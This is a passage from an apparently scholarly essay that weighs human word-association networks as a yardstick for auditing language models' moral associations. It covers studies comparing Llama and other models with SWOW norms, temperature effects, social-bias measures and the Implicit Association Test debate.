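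For "cigarette", the Ramezani and Xu keywords include "cancer", "unhealthy", "disease" and "death", which concern harm, and "stink" and "dirty", which concern disgust. Psychologists had already identified harm and disgust as the two causes. The list also includes "cigar", "tobacco" and "together", which don't give reasons. A comparison method based on word embeddings, which represent each word by the words that appear near it in text, did much worse, producing mostly brand names and misspellings of "cigarette".

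With no human list of correct reasons to test against, Ramezani and Xu asked GPT-4 why some people see each cue as a moral issue and used its keywords as a "silver standard". On average, 15% of the network's keywords, or about four of 25, were on GPT-4's list, compared with about one of 25 for word embeddings. The network's keywords included 10% of GPT-4's. The F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 0.12 for the network and 0.04 for the embeddings. The match was unusually good for "cigarette", where seven of the 19 keywords they print are also on GPT-4's list.

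These results are weak and hard to interpret. GPT-4's list for "cigarette" has no word for disgust, so "stink" and "dirty" count as mistakes, even though the psychological research supports them. The test also scores the human data by their agreement with a language model, whereas an audit would need to do the reverse. Someone would have to ask people for their reasons to find out whether the keywords capture them. Until then, an auditor can use the keywords as suggestions about what to look into, but not as an account of why people object to something.

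### A test of change during the pandemic

Moral views change, and a useful yardstick should change with them. Ramezani and Xu tested whether word associations do, using data from *The Pandemic in Words* (Laurino, De Deyne and colleagues, 2023) in Rioplatense Spanish, the variety spoken in Argentina and Uruguay. One group of participants gave associations for a set of cue words between December 2013 and March 2020, and another group responded to the same cues during the COVID-19 pandemic, between December 2020 and April 2022. The cues included 107 words related to the pandemic, such as "protocol", 119 emotion words, 108 words for disrupted routines, such as "tourism", and 150 control words, such as "rain".

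Ramezani and Xu predicted that, among the words whose moral associations had increased, the pandemic words would show the largest increases, and they did. Their increases were larger than those of the control words (p = 0.04) and the routine words (p ≤ 0.01), but the difference from the emotion words fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

A less encouraging result is that 43 of the 107 pandemic words (40%) gained moral associations, compared with 64 of the 150 control words (43%). Pandemic words were thus no more likely than words like "rain" to gain moral associations, and differed only in how much they gained. Much of the change was probably chance, because the Rioplatense norms have about 70 people per cue, so one or two extra moral responses are enough to raise a word's score. The researchers had also translated their list of moral words from English with Google Translate,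 which doesn't distinguish Rioplatense from other Spanish.

The network therefore seems able to detect a large moral shift across a group of related words. An auditor will more often care about a single word, and the test offers little evidence that the network can detect a shift in just one. If the score for one practice rose between two rounds of collection, the rise could easily be noise unless it was large or many more people had answered.

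### What the yardstick costs

The main expense of this method is collecting answers from people. Once the norms exist, scoring takes one division per cue, and a laptop can score all 12,000 English cues in moments. Ramezani and Xu contrast this with the heavy computation that language models need, but the contrast matters less to an auditor, who has to query a language model anyway.

The German SWOW norms show how much work it takes to build a human word network. Aeschbach and colleagues collected responses from 2012 to 2025, and the final set covers 5,877 cues, about half as many as the English set. They recruited nearly 24,000 unpaid participants through radio interviews, newspaper articles, social media and advertisements on public transport in several cities. They then excluded about 8% of the participants for poor-quality answers and corrected the spelling in the remaining responses.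 They used a language model for the 2.8% of responses that neither a spell-checker nor Wikipedia could settle. In a test, the model's corrections were right about two-thirds of the time. They also published the raw responses, so an auditor who wants a purely human yardstick can undo the model's corrections.

Norms also go out of date. The English collection ended in 2018, so it can't reflect any change in moral views since then, and repeating it in full would again take tens of thousands of people. A smaller update is more realistic. Getting answers from 100 people on each of 100 new cues would take 10,000 trials, or about 560 to 710 participants at 14 to 18 cues each.

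## The alternative of comparing a model's own associations with people's

A researcher can also give a language model the word-association cues that people answered, build a network from its responses and look for places where it differs from the human network. This method avoids the leaked questionnaires and wording effects that make direct questions unreliable, because nobody has to ask the model a moral question. It also takes only about 1.2 million very short prompts and no volunteers.

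Comparing associations tests which words the model connects, but an auditor usually wants to know what the model will tell someone who asks whether an action is wrong.

### Building a network from Llama's answers

Xiang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, the same instructions as the human participants. These describe a game that helps scientists understand how people organise meaning in a "mental dictionary". The researchers gave the model each of more than 12,000 cues 100 times, to match the 100 people who had answered each cue.

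Running one model 100 times isn't like asking 100 people, because the model may give the same answer every time. The setting that controls this is its temperature. If a model gives answer $i$ the probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ the probability is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose the model is choosing between two answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At a temperature of 2.1 these become 0.74 and 0.26, so the less likely answer appears more than twice as often. (Real models choose pieces of words, so the effect builds up over a longer answer.)

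Xiang and colleagues tried a range of temperatures on 400 random cues and compared the variety and reliability of Llama's responses with those of people's responses. They measured variety by counting the different words in the responses. To measure reliability, they split the responses to each cue into two halves, correlated the strength of each association in one half with its strength in the other, and adjusted the correlation $r$ to $2r/(1+r)$ because each half holds only half of the data. Raising the temperature increased variety and lowered reliability, and at a temperature of 2.1 both came close to the human values.

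They then checked the responses to 279 cues from the MFD. Llama's most common response was almost always one that people had also given, and the same was true of nearly 80% of its ten most common responses. This test is lenient, because a response counts as a match however few people gave it. For "prejudice", people's most common response was "pride", presumably because of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, and Llama's was "bias". Llama never answered "pride", but its "bias" counts as a match because somebody else also gave that answer.

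The resulting networks have the same 12,216 words. The human network has 963,043 links, or 1.3% of all possible pairs, while Llama's has 502,174, or 0.7%. Any two words are at most three steps apart in the human network and at most four in Llama's.

To add moral content, the researchers gave 626 seed words from the MFD their scores on the five foundations and spread these through each network with Zhou and colleagues' formula. They chose $\alpha$ separately for each network, but the preprint's main text gives 0.75 for the human network and 0.9 for Llama's, while an appendix gives the reverse. The discrepancy could matter, because the average route is three steps long at 0.75 and nine at 0.9. Xiang and colleagues argue that Llama's network needs a higher $\alpha$ because scores travel less easily through its sparser links, which fits only the values in the main text. They also report that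 accuracy changes little with $\alpha$ below a threshold, so the broad results may hold either way. A replication should still run both networks at both values, in case some of the differences between them come from $\alpha$ alone.

### Shared virtues and different vices

Each word's overall score is the sum of its scores on the five foundations, rescaled to make the two networks comparable. The ten most extreme words in each direction are:

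| Most negative, people | Most negative, Llama | Most positive, people | Most positive, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| disgusting | betrayal | church | church |
| traitor | prejudice | religion | kindness |
| vomit | cheating | God | religion |
| hurt | disgusting | priest | priest |
| dirty | discrimination | holy | prayer |
| pain | dishonest | religious | bible |
| bad | deception | catholic | faith |
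| thief | dishonesty | kind | family |
| gross | racism | caring | compassion |
| sick | infidelity | worship | holy |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that Llama agrees with people more about virtues than about vices. Four words appear in both positive lists, and others are close in meaning, such as "kind" and "kindness". The negative lists share only "disgusting", which is tied most strongly to sanctity in the human network but to fairness in Llama's. Six of the ten human vices belong mainly to sanctity, and most of these describe bodies and dirt, while nine of Llama's belong mainly to fairness. The contrast isn't perfect, since the human list also includes the social vices "traitor" and "thief".

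The agreement about virtues is less impressive than it looks, because all four shared words are religious. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the long and positive history of religion in Western culture. It could also arise because religious words evoke one another, so a few positive seeds among them would raise the scores of the whole group in any network built from English.

Llama's responses differ from people's more than its scores do. Among the responses to "priest" that people gave and Llama never did, "pedophile" was one of the four most common. People also answered "religion" with "war" and "fear", and Llama gave neither. Yet "priest" is the fourth most positive word in both networks. An auditor who compared only the scores would miss a harsh moral association that many people make and the model doesn't, perhaps because its developers trained it to avoid such remarks.

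Llama's extreme scores for social vices also need careful interpretation, because they may reflect its repetitive vocabulary rather than strong condemnation. "Betrayal" scores −43 in Llama's network, while the lowest human score is −28, for "disgusting". Llama's answers to "discrimination" include "prejudice", "racism", "bias" and "inequality", and its answers to "racism" include "prejudice", "discrimination", "bigotry" and "inequality". These words form a tight cluster in which negative scores pass back and forth and build up. People also answered "racism" with "black" and "white", which carry some of the score to words with many unrelated associations.

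People also use more of a word's meanings. They answered "kind" with "type" and "sort", and "gross" with "net" and "large", but Llama gave none of these responses. These differences affect moral scores even though they have nothing to do with morality.

### Are Llama's associations colder?

Xiang and colleagues also found that Llama's responses to vice words were less emotional and more abstract than people's. For each foundation, they took the 50 most negative words from each network, pooled the two lists and compared the responses. Each cell below gives the figure for people, then the figure for Llama.

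| Cues | Responses on the emotion list | Emotional intensity | Concrete responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 72%, 61% | 4.24, 4.10 | 35%, 24% |
| Fairness | 67%, 54% | 3.71, 3.77 | 24%, 12% |
| Loyalty | 69%, 54% | 3.80, 3.82 | 24%, 12% |
| Authority | 67%, 59% | 3.78, 4.10 | 29%, 16% |
| Sanctity | 69%, 58% | 3.81, 3.60 | 40%, 33% |
| All negative words | 66%, 55% | 3.30, 3.17 | 42%, 36% |

The first column is weak evidence about emotion. The researchers counted a response as emotional if it appeared in a list of more than 13,000 English words that people had rated on a scale from sleepy and calm to excited, so even calm words counted. The list also gives words in their dictionary forms, so it may leave out plurals like "stereotypes" and "biases", which Llama often produced.

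Intensity, which uses the ratings themselves, is a better measure, and the results for it are mixed. People's responses were significantly more intense for sanctity and for negative words overall. Llama's were more intense for authority, and the other three differences weren't significant. In *The truth is no diaper*, however, Vintar and Javoršek (2025) found that the models they tested tended to amplify the emotional load of emotional cue words, though the models' responses were also more predictable than people's. It is too early to call language models' associations unemotional.

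The finding about concreteness is more consistent, but it may have little to do with morality. *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) divided the concreteness of each first response by that of its cue, for 490 cues of every kind. The average was 1.14 for people and 1.18 for the same Llama model, a negligible difference. People moved further than the models towards concrete words when the cue was abstract, and less far when it was already concrete. Many words for vices are abstract, so a gap like the one Xiang and colleagues found could appear for any set of abstract words. Comparing words for vices with equally abstract words that have no moral content would show whether it does.

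### Other norms made by models

*The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (Abramski, Improta and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest public collection of model associations, the LLM World of Words (LWOW). The researchers gave each of three small models every SWOW cue 100 times. They wrote their own prompt, which included an example (for "sea", the answer "water, beach, sun") and asked for answers as short as possible. To build networks, they kept only words found in WordNet, a lexical database, and dropped any link that came from a single response.

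| | People | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different responses | 116,640 | 41,369 | 105,367 | 15,275 |
| Links in the filtered network | 317,344 | 199,103 | 546,866 | 64,599 |
| Human links missing from the model's network | – | 69% | 70% | 84% |
| Correlation with human reaction times | −0.63 | −0.62 | −0.61 | −0.66 |

Even among words that appear in both the model's network and the human one, each model lacks more than two-thirds of the connections that people made.

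Surprisingly, Llama's network has 1.7 times as many links as the human network here, whereas in Xiang and colleagues' study it had about half as many. Some of this reversal must come from the filters, since Xiang and colleagues kept only words that were also cues. The prompt and the temperature probably contributed too. A model's associations, like its answers to moral questions, evidently depend on how they are collected. Xiang and colleagues tested several temperatures but only one prompt.

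Some of the models' variety is also spurious. Mistral often answered "input" or "output", which are reasonable responses to "feedback" but look like words copied from the instructions when the cue is "monkey". Nearly half of the words in Llama's filtered network don't appear in the human one.

The last row of the table comes from simulated priming. For each of 50 targets, Abramski and colleagues activated a related and an unrelated prime in each network, let the activation spread and recorded how much reached the target. In all four networks, the targets that received more activation were those that people recognise faster. Haiku's network did slightly better than the human one with about a fifth as many links, so a good score on this test, as on Kinney's, is weak evidence that a network resembles people's.

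Zhang and Ma compared the human and LWOW responses to 610 moral cue words from the MFD. Fewer than half of the words in the combined networks appeared in both the human network and the model's. The words still fell into similar clusters more often than expected by chance, most consistently for Mistral. Models and people therefore group moral words in partly similar ways, but their individual associations often differ. Those associations matter more than the clusters to an auditor who wants to know what people associate with a particular practice.

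LWOW's creators didn't report the temperature they used, and Rodriguez and colleagues write that they asked for it without success. This omission affects all the work based on LWOW, including Zhang and Ma's comparison and *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026), which also compares the LWOW responses with the human ones.

To test the effect of temperature, Rodriguez and colleagues collected new responses from three models at four temperatures. Higher temperatures made the responses more varied but less typical of people's. People gave 30 different first responses to "beach". At a temperature of 1, Mistral gave 17, Llama gave four and Qwen 2.5 32B gave only "sand", which was also the response of about half of the people. The researchers describe Qwen, the largest of the three models, as imitating a single "prototypical" participant. Raising the temperature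 makes such a model produce words to which it assigns a low probability, whereas people's answers vary because people differ from one another. A Catholic and a survivor of abuse may respond differently to "priest", and temperature isn't designed to reproduce such differences.

Larger models don't clearly close the gap. *Evaluating language model alignment with free associations* (Wulff, Hussain and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with the English SWOW norms. The model matched some general features of how people respond, but its alignment with people varied by topic and was poor for controversial ones such as religion and nationality. It also represented some demographic groups, such as men and women, unequally well. The size of these differences is unclear because only a one-page abstract without figures was published. The result for religion and the shared religious virtues in Xiang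 and colleagues' study seem to conflict, but both can be true because two sets of responses can differ a good deal and still produce similar moral scores, as the example of "priest" shows.

Rodriguez and colleagues also summarise work by Xiao and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B gave less diverse responses than people, but that the models' networks predicted human judgments of relatedness almost as well as the human network did. Song, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better?*, tried five association tasks and found that neither prompted language models nor older word embeddings performed like people on all five. These models are all at least a generation behind the current ones, so the figures may be out of date, though the dependence on prompts and temperature will probably last longer.

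### Simulated priming and social bias

In their 2025 study of social bias, Abramski and colleagues used the LWOW and SWOW networks to measure how strongly a group word activates other words. For gender, they activated five pairs of words, such as "feminine" and "masculine", and recorded how much activation reached 50 adjectives that people stereotypically apply to women or men. For religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, they tested whether a group word mostly activated pleasant or unpleasant words.

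The human network had the strongest gender stereotypes of the four. In it, "muslim" also had less pleasant associations than "christian", while the reverse was true for Mistral and Llama. People showed almost no bias on sexual orientation, but Llama favoured "gay" and "lesbian" over "bisexual". In all four networks, "african" had less pleasant associations than the other ethnic labels. Abramski and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected some biases.

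A model would become more prejudiced on some of these measures if its associations moved closer to those in the human network. The comparison can show where the model differs from people, but someone still has to decide whether each difference is a fault or an improvement.

The study also shows that results can depend on how activation is normalised. The researchers had to normalise it because well-connected words collect a lot of activation whatever the prime. They could divide each value by the sum of the values in its row or column (the L1 norm) or by the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm). The two methods gave similar patterns for gender and pleasantness, but not for emotions towards American political parties. With the L1 norm, people associated anger and disgust more with Republicans and trust more with Democrats, while Llama showed the opposite pattern for all eight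 emotions. With the L2 norm, the human network tied every emotion, including both joy and sadness, more strongly to Republicans.

Abramski and colleagues chose the L1 norm because its results fitted a theory in which joy and sadness are opposites. They are open about this, and the choice is sensible, but it means they used the human result to help decide how to measure the models. An auditor should make such choices before looking at the results, or report both versions.

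### From associations to behaviour

Xiang and colleagues suggest that a model with a distorted "moral map" might misjudge how serious a harm is. They didn't test this, and they leave the link between associations and behaviour in ethical tasks to future work. Abramski and colleagues also say it is uncertain how far association networks predict what happens in areas like healthcare and recruitment.

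There is some evidence of a link for social bias. Bai and colleagues devised a test in which a model pairs each word in a list with one of two others, such as matching career and family words with "Ben" or "Julia". *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that most of the models they tried passed direct tests of bias but still made stereotyped pairings. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that these biases affect the models' later decisions. This supports the idea that associations can reveal what direct questions miss.

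Unlike free association, the pairing test shows the model both options, so the model may infer what the researcher is measuring. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) argues that the test is indirect but not necessarily implicit, since an indirect question can still get a deliberate answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with and without reasoning on the same test and found that reasoning lowered some bias scores. Many current models reason before they give moral advice, so associations collected without reasoning may be a poor guide to that advice.

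*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) reports the closest test of the link for moral matters, a study of altruism in 24 models. Each model sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" under "self-interest" or "other-interest". It then chose between a selfish and a generous option in 17 situations, usually as advice to a friend. One situation was whether to spend a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbour move. The models averaged 0.87 on the association score, which runs from −1 to 1, and chose the generous option 65.6% of the time.

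The two measures correlated at 0.22 across models, which wasn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.19 to 0.57, so the study can't rule out a fairly strong relationship. Ten of the 24 models scored above 0.9 on the association test, and with so little variation in scores, a correlation is hard to detect. The sorting task is also very easy, since anyone who knows what "selfish" means will put it under "self-interest". The models' descriptions of their own altruism didn't significantly predict their choices either (the correlation was 0.36), so Andric's results give no reason to prefer direct questions.

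Comparing individual models is more informative than the correlation. Grok 4 Fast scored 0.99 on associations and chose the generous option 56% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and chose it 85% of the time. Two models can therefore connect the same words with generosity but give quite different advice about it.

A better test would collect free associations and answers to ordinary moral questions from the same model. A researcher could take the words whose moral scores differ most between the model's network and the human one, write several short cases about each, and ask both the model and people to judge them. If associations matter, the model's verdicts should differ from people's more often on those words than on words where the networks agree, and in the direction the scores predict. Llama's associations and the human norms already exist, so the main expense would be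 collecting human verdicts on a few hundred cases.

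## The objection that association is not moral judgment

People can associate a thing with a moral word without meaning it as a judgment. Of the participants who answered "priest" with "pedophile", some may distrust priests in general, while others probably remembered news reports and think well of the priests they know. Participants don't give reasons for their answers, so both kinds count equally as moral responses. When a model's answers differ from the network, the only cause may be a stereotype that most of the participants would also reject.

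Social psychologists have argued over the same problem in the study of prejudice. Much of their evidence comes from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a sorting task that measures how quickly people respond. In one version, participants press one key for flower names and pleasant words, and another for insect names and unpleasant words. Then the pairings switch, and insect names share a key with pleasant words. Most people sort faster under the first pairing, and researchers take the difference in speed as a measure of how much more strongly people associate flowers than insects with pleasant things.

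### Knowing a stereotype without accepting it

In *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test*, Karpinski and Hilton (2001) proposed that IAT scores reflect the associations people have met in their surroundings, whether or not they accept them. In one study, participants took a test comparing apples with candy bars and were then offered a choice between the two. Their stated preferences predicted the choice, but their IAT scores didn't. The scores also favoured apples more than the participants' own ratings did, which fits the good reputation of apples. In a further study, exposure to new associations changed people's IAT scores but not their stated attitudes. People have little reason to hide what they think of apples, so embarrassment can't easily explain the apple result. By the same reasoning, a contented smoker who answers "cigarette" with "unhealthy" may be repeating a warning label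 rather than expressing their own view.

Olson and Fazio (2004), in *Reducing the Influence of Extrapersonal Associations on the Implicit Association Test*, made the narrower claim that the IAT is influenced by "extrapersonal" associations, which a person has in memory but doesn't use to evaluate the thing. Someone with a peanut allergy, for example, still knows that other people like peanuts. When Olson and Fazio reworked the IAT to focus on personal likes and dislikes, White participants showed less racial prejudice, and the scores correlated more strongly with stated attitudes. Nosek and Hansen, in *Personalizing the Implicit Association Test increases explicit evaluation of target concepts*, replied that the new version leads people to rate the things deliberately, which would explain the stronger correlation.

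Olson and Fazio did not equate personal associations with endorsed ones. People can have unwanted attitudes that they try to correct. So even a network free of second-hand stereotypes might differ from the judgments its participants would defend.

A negative association can also come from sympathy. In two of the three studies in *Are members of low status groups perceived as bad, or badly off?*, participants learned to associate an invented group, the Noffians, with words like "oppressed" and "maltreated". They then showed more automatic prejudice against Noffians. Similarly, in a count of moral words, a response like "oppression" would lower a group's polarity even if the person who gave it sympathized with the group.

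Tetlock and Arkes (2004) argued more generally, in *The Implicit Prejudice Exchange*, that how fast someone sorts words cannot by itself show whether that person deserves censure, because that also depends on moral assumptions. They also complained that researchers could count almost any result in the test's favour, taking a positive correlation with stated attitudes as a sign that the test worked and a zero correlation as a sign that it measured something new. An auditor could make the same mistake by treating every agreement with a survey as support for the network and every disagreement as a fault in the survey. To avoid this, the auditor should decide beforehand what result would count against the network.

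### Evidence that the associations are people's own

Nosek and Hansen's *The associations in our heads belong to us* provides the best evidence against the sceptics, from 95 topics and about 100,000 participants. If IAT scores reflect cultural knowledge, people who think their culture strongly prefers one thing to another should have stronger scores in that direction, whatever they themselves prefer. People's view of their culture predicted their scores weakly, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.11. This fell to 0.016 once the analysis included their own attitudes, which had an effect of 0.84. Abortion and sexual orientation were among the topics on which people's own attitudes predicted their scores best.

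This is strong evidence against one version of the sceptical view, but people may not be able to report everything they have absorbed from a culture. Nosek and Hansen distinguish what people think others believe from the experience that shaped their associations. *The influence of experimentally created extrapersonal associations on the Implicit Association Test* (Han, Olson and Fazio, 2006) shows how such experience can matter. Participants learned that one new object was good and another bad, and some then watched a video of children who preferred the bad one. Those who watched it called the children's opinions silly, but the video still affected their IAT scores. Han and colleagues regard this influence as contamination. Nosek and Hansen regard it as how automatic evaluation normally works, because they think memory doesn't mark associations as one's own or someone else's.

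Another reason the result doesn't fully carry over to word networks is statistical. Nosek and Hansen explained why some individuals have stronger associations than others, whereas a network pools the answers of everyone who saw a cue. A stereotype that every participant had absorbed equally would shift the pooled score but add nothing to the differences between individuals, so a correlation couldn't detect it.

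In Nosek and Hansen's study of racial attitudes, 142 students reported feeling an average of 0.6 points warmer towards White than Black Americans on a scale from −8 to 8, but they put American society's preference at 2.9 points. A pooled association score could be close to either the personal or the cultural average. Unlike the IAT, free association gives people time to censor their answers, which might bring a network closer to what they are willing to say, but not necessarily to what they believe.

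### Intuitions, associations and propositions

How much this objection matters depends partly on where moral judgments come from. In Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model (2001), a judgment usually begins as a quick feeling that something is good or bad, and reasoning comes later, mostly to justify it to other people. If he is right, first reactions are most of what an auditor wants to measure, and considered answers may be partly rationalisation. But Haidt's intuitions are reactions to an act or a person rather than to a word, so someone can quickly answer "prejudice" with "pride" without having any intuition about prejudice.

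In Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen's two-process model (2006), one process activates associations whether or not the person thinks them true. The other turns the resulting feeling into a proposition, such as "I dislike this group", and checks it against the person's other beliefs. A person who finds a conflict may reject the proposition, but the association can remain.

Under this model, a network should match people's judgments where they accept their first reactions, as most people do about theft or kindness, and do worse where many people override those reactions, as with groups that their society stigmatises. An auditor could test this by comparing the network's errors on names of groups with its errors on names of actions.

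Jan De Houwer and Eric Mandelbaum think that even automatic evaluations depend on propositions, which state how two things are related and can be true or false. "I am good" and "I want to be good" connect the same ideas but describe different people. Mandelbaum points to experiments in which people came to like a stranger who was disliked by someone they disliked. If only associations mattered, the stranger's connection with a disliked person should have made people like the stranger less.

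These propositional accounts pose the biggest problem for methods that spread scores. A score spreads between two linked words whatever their relation, as with "joy" and "sorrow", so "abolitionist" would inherit part of the negative score of "slavery", although abolitionists opposed it. Negation and word order raise similar problems in longer descriptions. The direct count also loses the relation between words, but it doesn't compound the loss over several steps.

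Propositional accounts also give some support to treating the responses as evidence of belief. If automatic reactions depend on beliefs, someone who answers "cigarette" with "gross" may well believe that cigarettes are gross. A researcher who records only a link between the two words loses the content of that belief. Asking participants to explain their responses would recover some of it, and Chunhua Liu and others collected such explanations in 2022 for a data set called WAX.

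### Words with opposite scores

Xiang and colleagues list twelve words whose overall moral scores have opposite signs in the human network and in the one they built from Llama's responses. These words are a good test of the dispute because each difference could reflect an oddity in the model, a stigma in the human data or an error in the network.

| Word | People | Llama | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
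| politician | −6.6 | 6.5 | 13.1 |
| jail | 0.06 | −3.15 | 3.21 |
| Soviet | 2.27 | −0.44 | 2.71 |
| abortion | −0.45 | 1.5 | 1.95 |
| air | 1.09 | −0.73 | 1.82 |
| immigrant | −0.62 | 1.1 | 1.72 |
| homosexual | −0.55 | 1.03 | 1.58 |
| snob | 1.15 | −0.32 | 1.47 |
| plastic | 0.19 | −1.25 | 1.44 |
| capitalist | −0.16 | 0.97 | 1.13 |
| bees | 0.23 | −0.82 | 1.05 |
| commercial | −0.42 | 0.52 | 0.94 |

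Most of these scores are tiny. The human scores run from about −28 to 62, so "abortion" is less than 2% of the way from zero to the lowest human score. Llama's scores run from about −43 to 52, and the two scales are only roughly comparable. Xiang and colleagues rescaled each network's scores by their median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the scores from their median. The usual form of this method first subtracts the median. If they used that form, zero marks the median score in each network rather than moral neutrality, and half of all words lie within one unit of it. The scores for "abortion", "homosexual" and "immigrant" would then be among the closest to the median in the human network.

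The gap for "air" shows roughly how large a gap can be without any moral disagreement. It is larger than the gaps for "immigrant" and "homosexual" and nearly as large as the one for "abortion". Xiang and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores. Researchers could estimate them by repeatedly resampling the participants and recalculating the network, and should do so before reading much into a change of sign.

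"Politician" is the exception. Its human score is about a quarter of the way to the most negative word, and Llama's is an eighth of the way to the most positive. People probably endorse this association, since members of Congress regularly rank near the bottom in Gallup's polls on the honesty of professions. Llama's score is the unusual one, perhaps for the same reason that it never gave "pedophile" as a response to "priest". Of the twelve words, only "politician" clearly needs closer examination, though a reviewer might decide that a model shouldn't reproduce the public's contempt for a whole profession.

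The negative human score for "homosexual" looks more like a record of stigma than a majority view. In every year from 2011 to 2018, when SWOW collected its English responses, most Americans told Gallup that gay and lesbian relations were morally acceptable. The poll covers only Americans, but it gives no reason to think that Llama's mildly positive score is the mistaken one. The word itself may also lower the human score, since many people find it clinical or offensive and might react differently to "gay". Nosek and Hansen's results suggest that some of the negative associations came from people who disapproved of homosexuality. The pooled score mixes their answers with those of people who were thinking of discrimination.

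The same doubt applies to "immigrant". Most Americans in those years told Gallup that immigration was good for the country, which isn't quite a moral judgment of immigrants but doesn't suggest condemnation. The human score is tied mainly to the authority foundation, so responses about the law may have lowered it. Responses about hardship could also have lowered it, as in the Noffian experiments. Reading the responses would help to separate these explanations, because "illegal" suggests that people were thinking of the law and "poor" suggests that they were thinking of hardship.

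"Abortion" is harder to classify because there is no single public view for the model to match. Americans were closely divided in Gallup's polls, with slightly more calling it morally wrong than acceptable in most of those years. A score near zero could reflect this division or responses with no moral meaning. Xiang and colleagues illustrate their method with responses to "abortion" that include "choice", "right", "death" and "sad". Someone who supports legal abortion could give any of the four. Neither a human score of −0.45 nor a Llama score of 1.5 summarizes what people think well.

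The human network's positive score for "snob" is wrong, because hardly anyone uses the word as a compliment. The score is again tied mainly to authority, whose virtue side includes respect for rank. Words about wealth and status may have passed positive scores to "snob", even though people use it to criticise those who care too much about wealth and status. The score for "Soviet" may have a similar explanation. Its main foundation is loyalty, and the obvious response, "union", suggests solidarity outside the phrase "Soviet Union". Llama's negative scores for both words are closer to ordinary usage.

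### Unpleasant things and wrong things

Word networks can also mix morality with pleasantness, which psychologists call valence. In Xiang and colleagues' human network, "vomit" scores −27 and "thief" −24, although people blame thieves and don't usually blame anyone for being sick. "Pain" is also more negative than "thief". The moral foundations themselves are part of the problem, since sanctity covers disgust and contamination, and care covers suffering. A very negative score can therefore mean that people condemn something, pity those affected by it or don't want to touch it.

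In their historical study, Ramezani and colleagues tried to measure how much valence overlaps with moral polarity and moral relevance. They estimated a word's valence by giving each sentence in a collection of texts a sentiment score from −1 to 1 and averaging the scores of all the sentences containing that word. Across 20,788 concepts, valence correlated with moral relevance at −0.140 and with moral polarity at 0.445, which means that valence and polarity share about 20% of their variance. The researchers concluded that valence and moral polarity are related but not redundant.

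That conclusion is reasonable for their historical scores, but it says less about the associations themselves. The polarity scores in this comparison came from a neural network that estimated them from text. The average sentiment of sentences is also an indirect measure of how pleasant a word is, since "cancer" can appear in a cheerful sentence about a cure. Such noise lowers correlations. If $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of two measures, then

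$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}.$$

If the two measures had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 (invented figures), an observed correlation of 0.445 would imply a true correlation of about 0.70. A more direct test would correlate polarity scores computed from the SWOW responses with people's ratings of how pleasant the cue words are. Both data sets already exist, but the result would need careful interpretation because Ramezani and colleagues used the same kind of ratings to move moral words between their positive and negative lists.

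Ramezani and colleagues also compared disease words with other words of similar valence. The disease words still had higher moral relevance and more negative polarity, so unpleasantness alone doesn't explain their scores. But this may not show that people moralize disease, because a word list that includes contamination can count a response about illness as moral. Another control is more convincing. When the researchers used sentiment, relevance and polarity together to predict which side had won a war, only polarity was a significant predictor. But the prediction was right just 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

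An auditor could remove the part of each polarity score that pleasantness ratings predict. This would help with "vomit", but it would also remove some real moral content, because people tend to find wrongdoing unpleasant, so it is better to report the scores with and without the correction. If a gap between the network and a model disappears after the correction, it may reflect a difference in how unpleasant something is rated rather than in whether it is judged wrong.

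Language models also blend moral judgment with other kinds of evaluation. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for the internal components that change a model's answer to a moral prompt. They tested 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on pairs of short phrases that differed in a moral standard or in another standard, such as prudence or manners. When the prompt contained the word "morally", the same components, called attention heads, carried the same share of the effect for moral and non-moral standards (a ratio of 1.00). Without that word, the shares were nearly equal (0.90), and the heads also carried as much of the effect for phrases in which something good or bad merely happened to a person.

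The models could still tell the standards apart when asked, and 81 to 92% of the time they chose the same one as human annotators. But their verdicts depended largely on general mechanisms for evaluating things as good or bad. We would expect something similar in people if Haidt is right that moral judgment is part of a broader capacity for evaluation. On that view, some mixing of pleasantness and morality is part of moral judgment, and a method that removed all of it would measure a kind of judgment that people don't make.

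### Using associations only to choose cases

Defenders of the network can accept much of this and reply that a screening tool only has to pick out cases for people to review. It can do that without measuring moral judgment, as long as associations correlate well enough with judgments. For most topics they probably do. Even Karpinski and Hilton noted that the average IAT score usually favours the same side as people's average stated attitude, although individuals' scores often don't match their stated attitudes.

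This reply works only if the review uses evidence from outside the network. Nosek and Hansen's method suggests a simple way to get it. For each word on which the network and the model differ, an auditor could ask a new group of people whether what the word names is morally wrong, and whether they think most others would call it wrong. If the network matches the second set of answers but not the first, it probably reflects a stigma. If it matches neither, as seems likely for "snob", the network is wrong. If it matches the first set, the model's judgment is idiosyncratic.

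A larger weakness is that such a screen can't find a stereotype that people and the model share. For example, a search for differences in direction would miss "african", which had the least pleasant associations of the ethnic labels in all four of Abramski and colleagues' networks. To find shared stereotypes, an auditor would also have to review some words on which the network and the model agree, starting with the names of groups.

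## How well word networks agree with human moral ratings

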